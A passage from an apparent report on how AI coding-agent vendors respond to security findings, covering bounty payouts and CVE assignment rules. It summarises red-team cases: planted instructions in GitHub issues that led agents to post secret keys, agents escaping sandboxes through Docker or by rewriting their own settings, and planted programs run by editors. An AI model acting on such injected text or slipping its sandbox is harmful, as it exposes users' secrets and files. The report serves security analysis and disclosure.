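These conditions are easier to meet than they sound, because downloading a stranger's project puts any program it contains on the disk. Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that programmers open unfamiliar projects every day to inspect them. It noted that Workspace Trust is off by default, according to Cursor's documentation, and that restricted mode disables the AI features people buy Cursor for. It also questioned whether the setting would have blocked this attack, since the editor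 looked for Git while still loading the project.

The compiler comparison fails because a programmer who runs a compiler has asked it to process the project's code, but nobody asked Cursor to run a program from the project. Cursor's developers chose where the editor would look for Git, and only they could change that.

Other developers had already treated this mistake as a flaw in their own software. Git Credential Manager Core, a tool that stores Git passwords, had almost the same flaw in 2020, which was assigned CVE-2020-26233 and fixed. Mindgard lists several more Git tools whose developers solved the problem in the same way, by fetching Git only from a trusted location.

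Mindgard accepted that Cursor may set the limits of its bounty, but argued that the company still had to decide whether to protect its customers. In its July statement, Cursor discussed the bounty at length but did not mention changing the editor.

The outcome went against Cursor. VulnCheck, a security company and CVE Numbering Authority, published CVE-2026-63093 on 17 July with a CVSS score of 8.8 (VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026)). In August Cursor updated its forum post to say that the editor now finds Git by a checked full path and rejects any copy inside the open folder, and that users should install version 3.13.25 or later.

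In the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, Cursor's staff confirmed that they had changed the search itself and called a user's criticism of their communication "fair feedback". The original post still contains the shared-responsibility argument, directly above the notice of the fix.

### Known weaknesses of models

Vendors have a good reason not to treat prompt injection itself as a vulnerability. No model version is immune to it, so if every injected prompt that worked counted as a separate vulnerability, the CVE catalogue would fill with flaws that nobody could fix.

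Researchers can reply by citing David C's advice to assume that the model can be fooled. If vendors expect the model to fail, the sandbox and the approval prompt are there for when it does, so a report that they fail too describes a flaw in ordinary software.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the security company Cymulate disagreed over whether a flaw in Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, counted as a vulnerability. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, describes how an agent inside the sandbox could create its own security settings, which then took effect outside the sandbox the next time the user started Codex. OpenAI closed Cymulate's report as informational after eight days, replying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing those settings required the user's approval.

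The researchers answered that prompt injection was only one way to deliver the attack. In their demonstrations they instructed the agent directly, which showed that the sandbox could fail even without prompt injection.

OpenAI's second reason is much stronger, because there would be no flaw to report if an approval prompt always appeared. But Kalendarov and colleagues say that no prompt appears if the project has no settings folder yet, which is normal for a new project, and that their video shows this. OpenAI did not answer them on this point. Bugcrowd confirmed the closure on 19 March.

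Six days later, OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty, where a reporter could resubmit the same finding if the attack worked at least half the time.

### Documented behaviour

A vendor that documents a risk can argue that it has told users where protection ends. Some people need an agent with wide powers, and a vendor can reasonably offer them one with a warning. Documentation also makes the security policy explicit. If the manual states that the sandbox doesn't protect a certain resource, an agent that reaches that resource doesn't violate the policy.

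A vendor could excuse almost any flaw by describing it on a page that few customers read. A warning also has to be specific, because users can't learn from "Use with care" that an agent meant to stay in one folder can reach the whole home directory.

Google cited its documentation when it answered a report from Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) says he sent nearly the same finding to Cursor, OpenAI and Google. Their coding agents on the Mac could use Docker Desktop, a common developer tool that runs outside the sandbox with broad rights, to reach files that the sandbox should have protected. The team behind Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, replied that this was not a bug because its documentation spelled out the risks. Lisichkin doesn't quote the documentation, so his account doesn't show how clear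 the warning was.

OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report. But it marked the report as informational and declined to issue a CVE identifier, because the attack depended on how the user had set up Codex. OpenAI explained that under its current permissions model, an agent can't connect to Docker unless the user has explicitly allowed it.

This is a better answer than Google's because it identifies a control that stops the attack by default. But it doesn't fully explain Lisichkin's result, since his attack worked when he had only started Codex with general network access on. OpenAI may have tightened its permissions after his test, or a user who allowed network access may unknowingly have allowed Docker as well.

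Cursor's users also had to turn on network access for the attack to work. Cursor still rated the flaw high severity, fixed it and published an advisory.

### Different answers to similar sandbox reports

Researchers sent several other findings to more than one vendor in 2026. The table shows how the vendors had responded by the time the researchers or the press published their accounts. A dash means the account includes no response from that vendor.

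| Finding | Anthropic | Cursor | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can change its own security settings from inside the sandbox (Cymulate, April) | Fixed in 16 days; bounty and CVE | – | No decision after 90 days | Closed as informational |
| Agent can reach protected files through Docker (Pillar, July) | – | Fixed; high severity; advisory | Documented, so not a bug | Paid; informational; no CVE |
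| Tool runs a program planted in the project on Windows (Cymulate, June) | – | Closed as informative | Valid; no patch | Closed as not applicable |
| Tool loads its settings from a shared Windows folder (Cymulate) | Fixed; CVE | Low severity with no promised fix, or no conclusive answer | Same as Cursor | Same as Cursor |

The closest comparison, in the first row, is between Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code protected its settings file only if the file already existed, and Codex had a very similar gap. Anthropic received its report on 5 January, accepted it the next day and released a fix on 21 January. By 6 February it had paid a bounty and issued CVE-2026-25725, with a CVSS score of 7.7. OpenAI closed its report without a fix. The products differ in detail, but nothing in the researchers' account suggests a difference large enough to explain the opposite decisions.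 Google acknowledged the report it received on the day it arrived, but had not reached a decision when Cymulate published on 7 April.

The planted-program finding is the same type of flaw that Mindgard found. Cursor closed Cymulate's report about its command-line tool after eight days, saying that findings of this kind "lack an attack vector". OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who can replace Git on a machine already has access to the system, but the attacker in the report replaces nothing and only publishes a project for someone else to download. GitHub also received the report. Its Copilot command-line tool ran the planted program before asking the user whether to trust the folder. GitHub paid a bounty and later reduced the severity rating to low.

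For the shared-folder finding, Anthropic moved the settings to a protected location and assigned CVE-2026-35603. The move could disrupt companies that had configured the old location, so Anthropic emailed affected customers beforehand, according to Cymulate.

Each of these vendors accepts some reports and refuses others. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists seven findings, including the one about Docker. OpenAI fixed a flaw in which Codex judged a command safe by its name alone, and paid a high-severity bounty for it. Cursor fixed three flaws that affected only its own product.

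Google classed two findings about Antigravity, its coding editor, as "other valid security vulnerabilities" and praised the quality of the reports. It then downgraded both, calling them difficult to exploit, and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google and the researchers therefore disagreed only about how serious the vulnerabilities were.

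Cursor fixed flaws that allowed sandbox escapes, which seems inconsistent with its July statement. That statement makes customers responsible for input such as hostile text in a project, and an attacker would typically begin a sandbox escape with such text. The company may have treated these flaws differently because a sandbox is an explicit promise, whereas Cursor had never promised that opening a folder was safe. If so, it recognised explicit security policies but overlooked implicit ones.

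Nearly all of these accounts were written by researchers whose employers sell products that address the problems described, and the researchers chose which findings to publish. The accounts are decent evidence of how vendors answered particular reports, but not of how often each vendor refuses.

### Which refusals the test supports

The CVE Program's test supports rejecting a report that shows only that a model followed planted text, because rule 4.1.2 excludes behaviour without a security impact. Rule 4.1.6 usually excludes a new wording that gets past a filter. Neither rule excludes Cymulate's report to OpenAI, because it concerned a specific gap in the protection of Codex's settings. The finding meets the definition of a vulnerability if, as the researchers say, no approval prompt appeared. OpenAI says one did appear, which would justify its refusal.

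A vendor's refusal to treat a flaw as a vulnerability has some support if the user approved the action that caused the harm. The Amazon Q commands ran without confirmation by default, which is the surprising behaviour that rule 4.1.3.2 describes. They could expose secrets or give an attacker control of the machine. Those findings should count as vulnerabilities under the 2026 rules.

Rule 4.1.7 supports Cursor's argument only for the planted program, which is malicious code and can't itself be a vulnerability. The flaw was in how Cursor searched for Git. That search let an attacker run code on a default installation and broke an expectation that most programmers hold, so it meets both halves of the definition. OpenAI's refusal of Cymulate's planted-program report fails for the same reason. Cursor could still exclude the flaw from its bounty, since the CVE rules don't govern rewards.

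Documentation helps a vendor less than Google assumed in its reply. Rule 4.1.3.4 allows but does not require a CNA to exclude a default setting, and only if the setting is both consistently well documented and widely known. The Docker attack depended on an option that users had to turn on in Cursor and that, according to OpenAI, requires explicit permission in Codex. Rule 4.1.3.5 is therefore more relevant, and it supports vendors more firmly.

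It still requires that users be able to understand the change they are making. Many people would expect an agent with network access to download things, but far fewer would expect it to gain access to their home directory. OpenAI's refusal is defensible if Codex asks for permission to use Docker separately and in clear terms, and Google's refusal is defensible if its documentation was equally clear. Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that still can't decide should assign an identifier.

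## What vendors pay for reports about AI agents

Each vendor decides how much to pay for a valid report. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10. GitHub paid $500 and Google paid $1,337 for reports of the same kind of attack, and Google reportedly paid another team $10,000 for a flaw in a different agent. Much of the difference comes from rules that have little to do with how much damage an attacker could cause.

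### How a vendor sets a reward

GitHub has the simplest method. Its staff assign each flaw to one of four severity classes, and since 27 July 2026 GitHub has paid a fixed amount for each class. Before that, it paid within a range, which left researchers uncertain and made extra work for staff, according to GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026). GitHub can still add a bonus for exceptional work.

As of May 2026, GitHub's *Rewards Structure* gives examples for each severity class. GitHub rates a flaw that runs an attacker's code in one of its apps as high severity if the victim only has to copy a project, and as medium if the victim must first do something with the project that nobody would expect to run code. Ines's attack begins with a request for a summary, so GitHub would probably rate it medium. Halden's team could score the same flaw at 8.8 on CVSS, near the top of that scale's "high" band.

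Google's rewards also depend on which product has the flaw. Its AI programme, which opened in October 2025, sorts products into three tiers. The flagship tier includes Search, the Gemini apps and the core office programs. The standard tier includes the coding agent Jules, and the third includes most other AI features. At launch, SecurityWeek reported a maximum of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for the same attack in a standard one. For theft of sensitive data, the maximum was $15,000 in both tiers.

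Before 2025, Google handled AI reports within its programme for abuse risks, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, staff rate an attack's probability and impact as high, medium or low, and the two ratings together determine the reward. An attack rated high on both can earn up to $13,337, one rated medium on both earns $1,337, and one rated low on both earns only a mention in Google's hall of fame. Impact depends partly on how many people use the product, which is not part of a CVSS base score.

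Vendors also pay more for better reports. Google pays extra for clear and novel reports, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* calculates that these bonuses can raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000. OpenAI reserves the top reward in its Safety Bug Bounty for reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and suggest a fix. The company keeps full discretion over the amount, according to SecurityWeek.

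Several of Anthropic's rules can reduce a payment, however serious the flaw is. Under its bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw and gives one bounty for several flaws with the same cause. It may choose to pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. The same amount applies when it passes a flaw to another company to fix. Its "non-core" category, which presumably pays less, includes most flaws in its GitHub Actions (add-ons that run automated jobs on a GitHub project) and flaws in any beta or research preview during the first month after release.

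Suppose Ines had found her flaw in a real vendor's agent instead of Tern. GitHub would probably pay her $2,000, or $7,500 if she belonged to its invited group. Google might pay up to $15,000 if the agent was in the standard tier. OpenAI's safety programme would pay at most $7,500, and nothing if the attack worked only once in 20 runs. Staff could still move the report to the security programme. Anthropic might have paid nothing in May 2026, because it was already working on a general fix for flaws that let commands skip Claude Code's approval prompts. It warned reporters that it would probably close such reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them.

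### Published minimums and maximums

The table lists the lowest and highest cash rewards in each programme. A dash means the vendor didn't state an amount in its announcement or policy.

| Programme | Lowest | Highest | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, public tier | $250 | $10,000 | July 2026 |
| GitHub, invited researchers | $1,000 | $30,000 or more | July 2026 |
| Google AI programme | $100 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | October 2025 |
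| OpenAI security bounty | $200 | $100,000 | Lowest 2023, highest March 2025 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | – | $7,500 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic bounty | $100 | – | May 2026 |

Google pays $100 for attacks that stop a standard product from working for other users, according to *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*, a report on a VPN website. OpenAI's $200 figure comes from its 2023 announcement of its security bounty. The company announced in *Security on the path to AGI* that it was raising the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, and Digit.fyi still listed $100,000 when the safety programme opened. Both OpenAI maximums may be higher now, since Ticong reported another increase in November 2026.

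The maximum rewards in OpenAI's two programmes differ by a factor of 13. OpenAI's staff decide which programme handles a report, and their decision could affect how much a reporter is paid for a prompt injection that gets an agent to leak a file.

In July, GitHub cut its bounties for most outside researchers by at least half. In May it listed $617 to $2,000 for a low-severity flaw, $4,000 to $10,000 for medium, $10,000 to $20,000 for high and at least $20,000 for critical. The public tier now pays $250, $2,000, $5,000 and $10,000, respectively. Invited researchers get $1,000, $7,500, $20,000 and at least $30,000, which is roughly what everyone could earn before.

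A researcher qualifies for an invitation with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Someone who qualifies with seven low-severity findings earns $1,750 for them, while an invited researcher would earn $7,000 for the same work.

Some valid reports earn no money. AWS had no public bug bounty when Johann Rehberger reported the Amazon Q flaws. Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes flaws below moderate severity. Cursor's programme was open only to invited reporters in January 2026. GitHub announced in *Raising the bar* that it would send branded merchandise instead of cash to people whose reports lead to a fix but don't show a significant security impact. Under Anthropic's policy, however, a report that leads only to a documentation change can earn $100.

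### The Comment and Control reports

The best comparison between vendors comes from Aonan Guan, a security engineer who found a way to steal secret keys from software projects through the AI agents that work on them. Guan first found the problem in an Anthropic agent, then tested agents from Google and GitHub with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan published the findings in *Comment and Control* on 15 April 2026.

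All three agents run in GitHub Actions, which can start an automated job whenever someone, including a stranger, proposes a change to a project or files a bug report. The job often has access to secret keys, such as the one through which the project is billed for using a language model. If the job runs an agent, the agent reads what the stranger wrote while it has access to those keys. Guan planted instructions in that text, and the agents posted the keys on GitHub, where an attacker could collect them. The name is a pun on "command and control", the usual term for the servers attackers use to direct machines they have taken over.

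| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot's coding agent |
| First response | Accepted; rated 9.3, later 9.4 | Accepted | Closed as known and not reproducible |
| Action reported by Guan | Blocked one command; added security advice to the documentation | None beyond the payment | Reopened the report; looking for ways to restrict access to the keys |
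| Payment | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

Guan's post doesn't give the dates of the three reports, so it's uncertain which version of each vendor's reward rules applied. The rules still help explain the amounts.

Anthropic paid Guan $100, the amount its May 2026 policy offers for a report that leads to new documentation. The payment came before that policy, but Anthropic may have already been using the same rule. The amount also fits Anthropic's reply to Guan that the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". If Anthropic regarded the finding as a risk for users to manage, it would pay for it as a documentation report.

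This reasoning doesn't fit well with a critical rating of 9.4. Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for security problems, and anyone can propose changes to a public project, so the tool has to read untrusted text. In Anthropic's favour, GitHub Actions by default withholds secret keys from jobs triggered by pull requests from forks (other users' copies of the project). The attack therefore mainly threatens projects whose maintainers have chosen a less safe setting. A CVSS base score doesn't account for how many projects do this, but a vendor can reasonably consider it when setting a reward. Even so, $100 is very little for a flaw that Anthropic itself rated critical.

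The $1,337 that Google paid Guan's team matches a standard amount in its grid for abuse reports. Google pays that amount if staff rate both the probability and the impact of an attack as medium, or if they rate one as high and the other as low. The match may be a coincidence, because 1337 is hacker slang for "elite" and Google has used the number in bounties for years. If Google used the table for its AI programme instead, the team received about 9% of the $15,000 maximum for data theft. But Gemini CLI Action isn't among the products that SecurityWeek named in the upper two tiers, so it may have had a lower maximum.

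GitHub at first rejected the report, calling the problem "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and saying it couldn't reproduce the attack. These reasons are hard to reconcile, since GitHub should have been able to reproduce a problem it already knew about. Perhaps its staff knew of the general weakness but couldn't get Guan's version to work.

Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code. GitHub had built a filter to keep secret keys away from the commands the agent runs, which showed that it had meant to prevent this kind of theft. The attack also got past a scanner that looks for keys in the agent's changes and a firewall that limits where the agent can send data. GitHub reopened the report, described the problem as an "architectural limitation" it had already identified, and paid $500 as a thank-you.

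The lowest reward on GitHub's list in May 2026 was $617, so the $500 was probably a goodwill payment and not a listed reward. The list gives credentials that leak into logs as an example of low severity and an app that sends credentials to the wrong server as an example of high severity. GitHub could have used those examples to justify paying anything from $617 to $20,000 for a report about stolen keys.

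The three findings were similar, but only Copilot's required a human step. Anthropic's and Google's agents could start work as soon as a stranger posted something, whereas a maintainer first had to assign the stranger's bug report to Copilot. GitHub's normal view of the page hid the planted instructions from the maintainer. Requiring a maintainer to act would justify a lower severity rating for Copilot than for the other two, but GitHub paid five times as much as Anthropic, so this difference can't explain the order of the payments.

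Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (The Register) that none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE identifier or published a security advisory by the time Guan's post appeared. Guan told her that some users were certainly still "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning they had set their projects to keep using an old release. Anthropic's new documentation would help people setting up the agent, but it wouldn't alert anyone who had already done so.

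A similar report would probably earn less under the vendors' later rules. Three weeks after Guan's post, Anthropic's bounty policy classed flaws in its GitHub Actions as non-core unless the reporter can show an effect on a core product. GitHub published its shared-responsibility argument the same month, but it fits the Copilot attack poorly because the maintainer chose a harmless-looking bug report and never saw the instructions in it. Guan's report would have a fair chance of a reward under GitHub's more specific Copilot rules of November 2026.

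### Larger awards

Hacktron, a security company, found a serious flaw in Antigravity, Google's coding editor, within weeks of its release in 2025. Hacktron's researcher sudi explains in *RCE in Google Antigravity* that a malicious web page could send requests to the editor's browser extension and save a file anywhere the user could write. An attacker could choose a folder whose programs run automatically when the computer restarts. Google fixed the flaw by making the extension check where requests come from.

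The often-quoted $10,000 reward for Hacktron's finding comes from *Google VRP Submission* (Labintsev, 2026), not from sudi's article. Labintsev's submission reports other flaws in Antigravity to Google and mentions Hacktron's finding to show that the new one isn't a duplicate. Labintsev also writes that Hacktron's attack leaked an internal security token, but sudi describes trying and failing to find a way to leak it. Labintsev seems to have got part of the attack wrong, so the $10,000 figure is plausible but not firmly established.

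If the figure is right, it is two-thirds of the $15,000 maximum for changing a victim's data in a standard AI product. But Google may well have used a different reward table, because its AI programme covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or similar system is integral, and Hacktron's attack didn't need to manipulate a model.

Google paid less at the time for attacks that did fool the model. Willison (2025) noted in November that Google's bounty site listed data theft and code execution by prompt injection through Antigravity's browser agent as known issues, so reporters could get no reward for them. Hacktron's method, for which Google reportedly paid $10,000, could also let an attacker run code on the user's computer. Both cases involved Antigravity and occurred within a few weeks of each other.

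Google did pay for a prompt injection in Antigravity soon afterwards. Pillar Security reported in January 2026 that planted text could get past Secure Mode, the editor's most restrictive setting, and run an attacker's code. Google fixed the flaw and paid the bounty under its AI categories, according to CSO Online (2026). The known-issues list evidently didn't exclude every prompt injection from bounties, and reporters still had a chance of being paid if they could show that a specific protection had failed.

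### Why payments say little about severity

Vendors pay bounties for information they don't already have, so the second person to report a critical flaw gets nothing, even if the vendor hasn't fixed it. A known flaw may be as dangerous as a new one, or even more dangerous because other people are likely to find it too.

Vendors also change their prices for reasons unrelated to how harmful a flaw is. GitHub offered any eligible reporter at least $20,000 for a critical flaw in early July 2026, but a month later it offered most of them $10,000. In 2026 Google raised its highest reward for attacks on the security chip in Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million but significantly cut standard payments for flaws in its Chrome browser, SecurityWeek reported. Google cut the Chrome payments because it was receiving too many long reports of little use and had internal tools that could explain a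 bug and suggest a fix, so it no longer needed to pay as much for a detailed write-up.

Payments are more informative when compared within a single programme. If GitHub pays $5,000 for one report and $250 for another under the same reward table, it considers the first flaw much more serious. Comparing Anthropic's $100 with Hacktron's $10,000 reveals far less, because the vendors, products, rules and types of attack all differ.

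The awards that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers are most likely to publish an amount that is impressive or insulting, while ordinary payments of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars attract little attention. Security companies write up findings that advertise their skills and can leave out the award, as Hacktron did. People whose reports a vendor rejects may not bother to write about them.

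Confidentiality rules hide other awards. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a separate scheme for problems such as jailbreaks, must sign a non-disclosure agreement before joining. In its main bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to keep even the existence of a flaw secret until it confirms in writing that they may disclose it. The cases that reach the press are not enough to work out a vendor's average payment for agent flaws or the share of reports it pays for.

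### Machine-written reports

Bug bounties depend on reports being harder to write than to check, and language models have reversed this. Suppose someone uses a model to send Halden 1,000 reports, of which 1% are valid and earn $250 each. The sender makes $2,500 for very little work. If an analyst needs half an hour to reject each of the other 990, Halden loses 495 hours, or about 12 working weeks, while Ines's report waits in the same queue.

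In May 2026 GitHub described a sharp rise in reports that had no working demonstration, relied on implausible attacks or covered problems its rules already excluded. It said some other companies had closed their programmes. GitHub does not object to researchers using AI, provided they check the results and show a real attack. It now closes reports in excluded categories as "not applicable", which can lower the sender's reputation score on HackerOne.

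GitHub's later changes target financial incentives more directly. Giving merchandise instead of cash for trivial findings removes the profit in reporting them. The limit of four initial submissions makes it pointless to send a thousand reports from one new account, and the higher rates for invited researchers reward people for a few good findings. These measures also reduce the pay of a capable newcomer who reports only one serious flaw.

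Anthropic's policy similarly requires a working demonstration with every report and lets staff close false or purely theoretical reports that came from a scanner or an AI.

These requirements are reasonable, but they are harder to meet for prompt injections, which don't work on every run. An analyst with a long queue has less time to retry a failed attack, and may take the failure as a sign that a model invented it. Guan overcame GitHub's first refusal by studying Copilot's code in detail, which many reporters couldn't have done.

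In March 2026, Google began refusing AI-generated submissions to the bounty program for its open-source software and asking for stronger proof. Many reports had included invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The stricter rules evidently didn't help enough, and Google paused product reports on 1 October. It said that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid.

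Google's pause of its open-source bug bounty covers flaws in the published software itself, including projects such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. In *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Markovic (2026) found that the reward table no longer listed amounts for such flaws, even in the most important projects. Google will still handle reports it received before October, and its cloud bounty may accept reports of flaws in some open-source code that affect its cloud products. It asks other reporters to try its remaining bounties or a separate scheme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

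Google's AI programme remains a separate route, so the pause doesn't end all payments for agent flaws, though it may affect some. Gemini CLI, for example, is open source. A reporter who tricks it with planted text can presumably still use the AI programme, but one who finds an ordinary coding mistake in it, with no model involved, has to work out whether another Google bounty covers it.

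## How CVE identifiers are assigned or refused

Vendors can set almost any terms for their bounties, but a vendor that joins the CVE Program as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must follow common rules when it assigns or refuses an identifier.

### Obligations and recommendations

If Ines wants a CVE identifier for her flaw in Tern, she has to ask Halden first. The CVE Program calls this the right of first refusal and gives it to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope fits the product best, usually the vendor. This makes it less likely that two organisations will number the same flaw, and it puts the first decision with the company that knows the code. But that company also has the most to lose from a public record of the flaw.

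If Halden refuses, Ines can turn to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs and rules on their disputes. The Root can pass the case to a CNA of last resort, which assigns CVE identifiers when no other CNA covers the flaw or the responsible CNA has refused. MITRE fills both roles in one branch of the programme, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA heads another.

The table lists the main assignment rules in the version that took effect in August 2026.

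| Rule | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.1.1 | Must | The best-placed CNA gets the first chance to assign |
| 4.2.1.2 | Must | If a flaw is public and that CNA refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a Root decides whether it is a vulnerability |
| 4.2.2.1 | Should | A CNA assigns if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will be public, and the product is in its scope |
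| 4.2.2.2 | Should | A CNA publishes and numbers a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires others to act or assess their risk |
| 4.2.3 | Must not | A CNA decides solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI |
| 4.2.14 | Mostly must | A CNA gives one identifier or several to a weakness that products share, depending on whether a safe design was possible |
| 4.4.3 | Should | A CNA that can't reach a clear decision assigns an identifier |
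| 3.2.4.2 | Must | A CNA offers a way to request identifiers without restrictive terms, or loses its right of first refusal |

Most of the obligations concern procedure. The CVE Program only recommends that a CNA assign an identifier to a given flaw, so Halden could admit that Tern has a vulnerability, decline to assign one and still comply. But Halden can't stop another CNA from assigning one. If a CNA seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules, its Root must review the case, and the programme's board may revoke its CNA status.

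A separate rule recommends assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists. Rule 4.2.2.2 also covers flaws that a vendor would rather fix quietly. It would apply to Ines's flaw even if Halden thought the flaw could do little harm, because Tern's users have to install version 2.4.1.

Under Rule 4.2.3, Halden may not refuse a CVE identifier if the "sole basis" is that Tern uses AI or partly runs in the cloud. Halden could still refuse one and comply with the rule by adding that it has already repaired its servers and that customers don't need to do anything.

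The CVE Program once allowed only the provider of cloud software to assign or request an identifier for a flaw in it, according to a contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list who signs as Art. Art was replying to a complaint that two flaws in hosted software no longer qualified for CVE identifiers, although the vendor had acknowledged them. Art thought it would have been acceptable, and even preferable, to keep the two records and mark them with the tag for hosted services. Some people who handle CVE records evidently still believed that cloud flaws didn't qualify.

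Suppose Halden accepts CVE requests only through its bug bounty, whose terms forbid reporters from publishing anything without Halden's consent. Every CVE record needs at least one public source besides the record itself, so Halden could block the record by withholding consent. Under Rule 3.2.4.2, which was new in August 2026, Halden would lose its right of first refusal, and Ines could go straight to another CNA.

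The CVE Program's reason for erring towards assignment under rule 4.4.3 is that a number lets people identify and discuss an issue, even if it turns out to be only "Vulnerability-like". If a consensus about such an issue develops, the programme must consider changing its rules. This could matter for prompt injection, since vendors and researchers still disagree about when it counts as a vulnerability.

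### The timetable after a refusal

If Halden had closed Ines's report on day 9 as expected behaviour, how quickly she could get an identifier would have depended mainly on whether she published the flaw. In the table, she contacts each organisation as early as the rules allow.

| Day | Ines publishes on day 45 | Ines keeps the flaw private |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Halden closes the report | Halden closes the report |
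| 10 | – | She asks Halden for an identifier; it must answer "in a timely manner" |
| 20 | – | Halden answers that no vulnerability exists; she tries to settle the matter with Halden, then opens a formal dispute |
| 45 | She publishes and asks Halden for an identifier | The dispute may still be open, since the assignment rules set no deadline |
| 48 | Halden has refused or let 72 hours pass; she informs the Root | – |
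| 51 | If the Root finds a vulnerability, its 72 hours to get an identifier assigned run out | – |
| 54 | If the identifier became public on day 51, the full record is due | – |

The date of Halden's answer, day 20, is an assumption, because the rules set no deadline for answering a request about an unpublished flaw. If Halden had announced beforehand that it doesn't assign CVE identifiers to flaws of this kind, Ines could have gone to the Root on day 45, and the Root would have had until day 48.

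The Root must direct another CNA "to assign as quickly as possible and no later than 72 hours" after it learns of the refusal. The rule is ambiguous about whether the 72 hours apply to the Root's instruction or to the assignment itself.

Either way, day 51 is an optimistic estimate. MITRE says that once a vendor has confirmed its refusal, MITRE's CNA of last resort treats the dispute as an ordinary request and ranks it among all other pending submissions. The dispute gets no more resources than a request about a product whose vendor isn't a CNA. MITRE also describes 2026 as a year of "substantial challenges", largely because of AI, so its queue is probably long.

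Ines would have an easier time getting a CVE identifier if Halden agreed that the flaw was a vulnerability but chose not to assign one. The August revision clarified that she could then ask a CNA of last resort directly, without a formal dispute. MITRE says disputes over refusals are common with vendors that have a "bug bar", meaning they assign identifiers only to flaws above a certain level of risk.

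Even if Ines won a private dispute, MITRE would not publish the record until the flaw was public. She gets firm deadlines only if she publishes, but publishing could expose Tern's users to attack if Halden hasn't changed anything. The trade-off is less severe when a vendor has refused to fix a flaw, since users then gain little from her silence unless the vendor changes its mind.

Another CNA can move quickly once a flaw is public. VulnCheck numbered Mindgard's Cursor finding three days after Mindgard published it.

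### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its CVE policy on 20 November 2025. The company generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, such as Codex CLI, including flaws that users have to fix by updating. It generally doesn't assign them to "server-side issues", which are flaws on its own machines. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content.

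Rule 4.2.3 already applied at that time, because the CVE Program's revision history lists no change to it since version 4.0.0 in May 2024. OpenAI would break the rule if it refused an identifier only because a flaw was on its servers. It could probably defend its policy by pointing out that users can't do anything about such flaws. But the recommendation in rule 4.2.2.1 has no exception for server-side flaws, so OpenAI departs from it whenever it refuses to assign an identifier to one that has become public.

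OpenAI's published policy may also let reporters skip the 72-hour wait. A CNA that documents in advance that it won't assign an identifier for a public flaw gives up that time, and the Root can take over immediately. OpenAI could reply that "generally" leaves room for exceptions and that it wants to judge each case.

The 72 hours could be a problem for OpenAI anyway, because it aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. If someone reports a public flaw and requests an identifier on a Friday morning, OpenAI could meet its target by replying on Wednesday, but the reporter could go to the Root on Monday.

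OpenAI also has a bug bar, under which it assigns CVE identifiers only to exploitable flaws that it considers "important security issues". It never assigns them to misconfigurations, informational findings or fixes that only add another layer of defence. Rule 4.1.3.5, which covers changes that users make to the defaults, gives some support for excluding misconfigurations. The exclusion of informational findings is harder to assess, because OpenAI decides which findings are informational. It classed both Cymulate's report about Codex's settings and Pillar's report about Docker as informational, which is enough to rule out an identifier under this policy.

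OpenAI doesn't mention prompt injection in the policy, so an attack that makes Codex send a user's files to a stranger could count as model behaviour, which is excluded, or as a threat to confidentiality, which is covered. The policy also covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. The CVE Program makes no such distinction, and anyone running an old copy of Codex CLI needs to update it regardless of who found the flaw.

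### Policies and practice at the other vendors

Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) only on 28 July 2026. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic's scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. This doesn't oblige Anthropic to assign a CVE identifier to every flaw in its services. It had previously published advisories for Claude Code on GitHub, which is a CNA and can assign identifiers to flaws in projects that it hosts.

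CNAs must publish guidance on how they assign identifiers. Anthropic issued its bounty policy in May 2026, before it became a CNA, and the policy doesn't cover how identifiers are assigned. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* applies to technical flaws in its own systems and gives classic examples, such as SQL injection and misconfigurations. Its separate coordinated disclosure policy is mainly about flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software.

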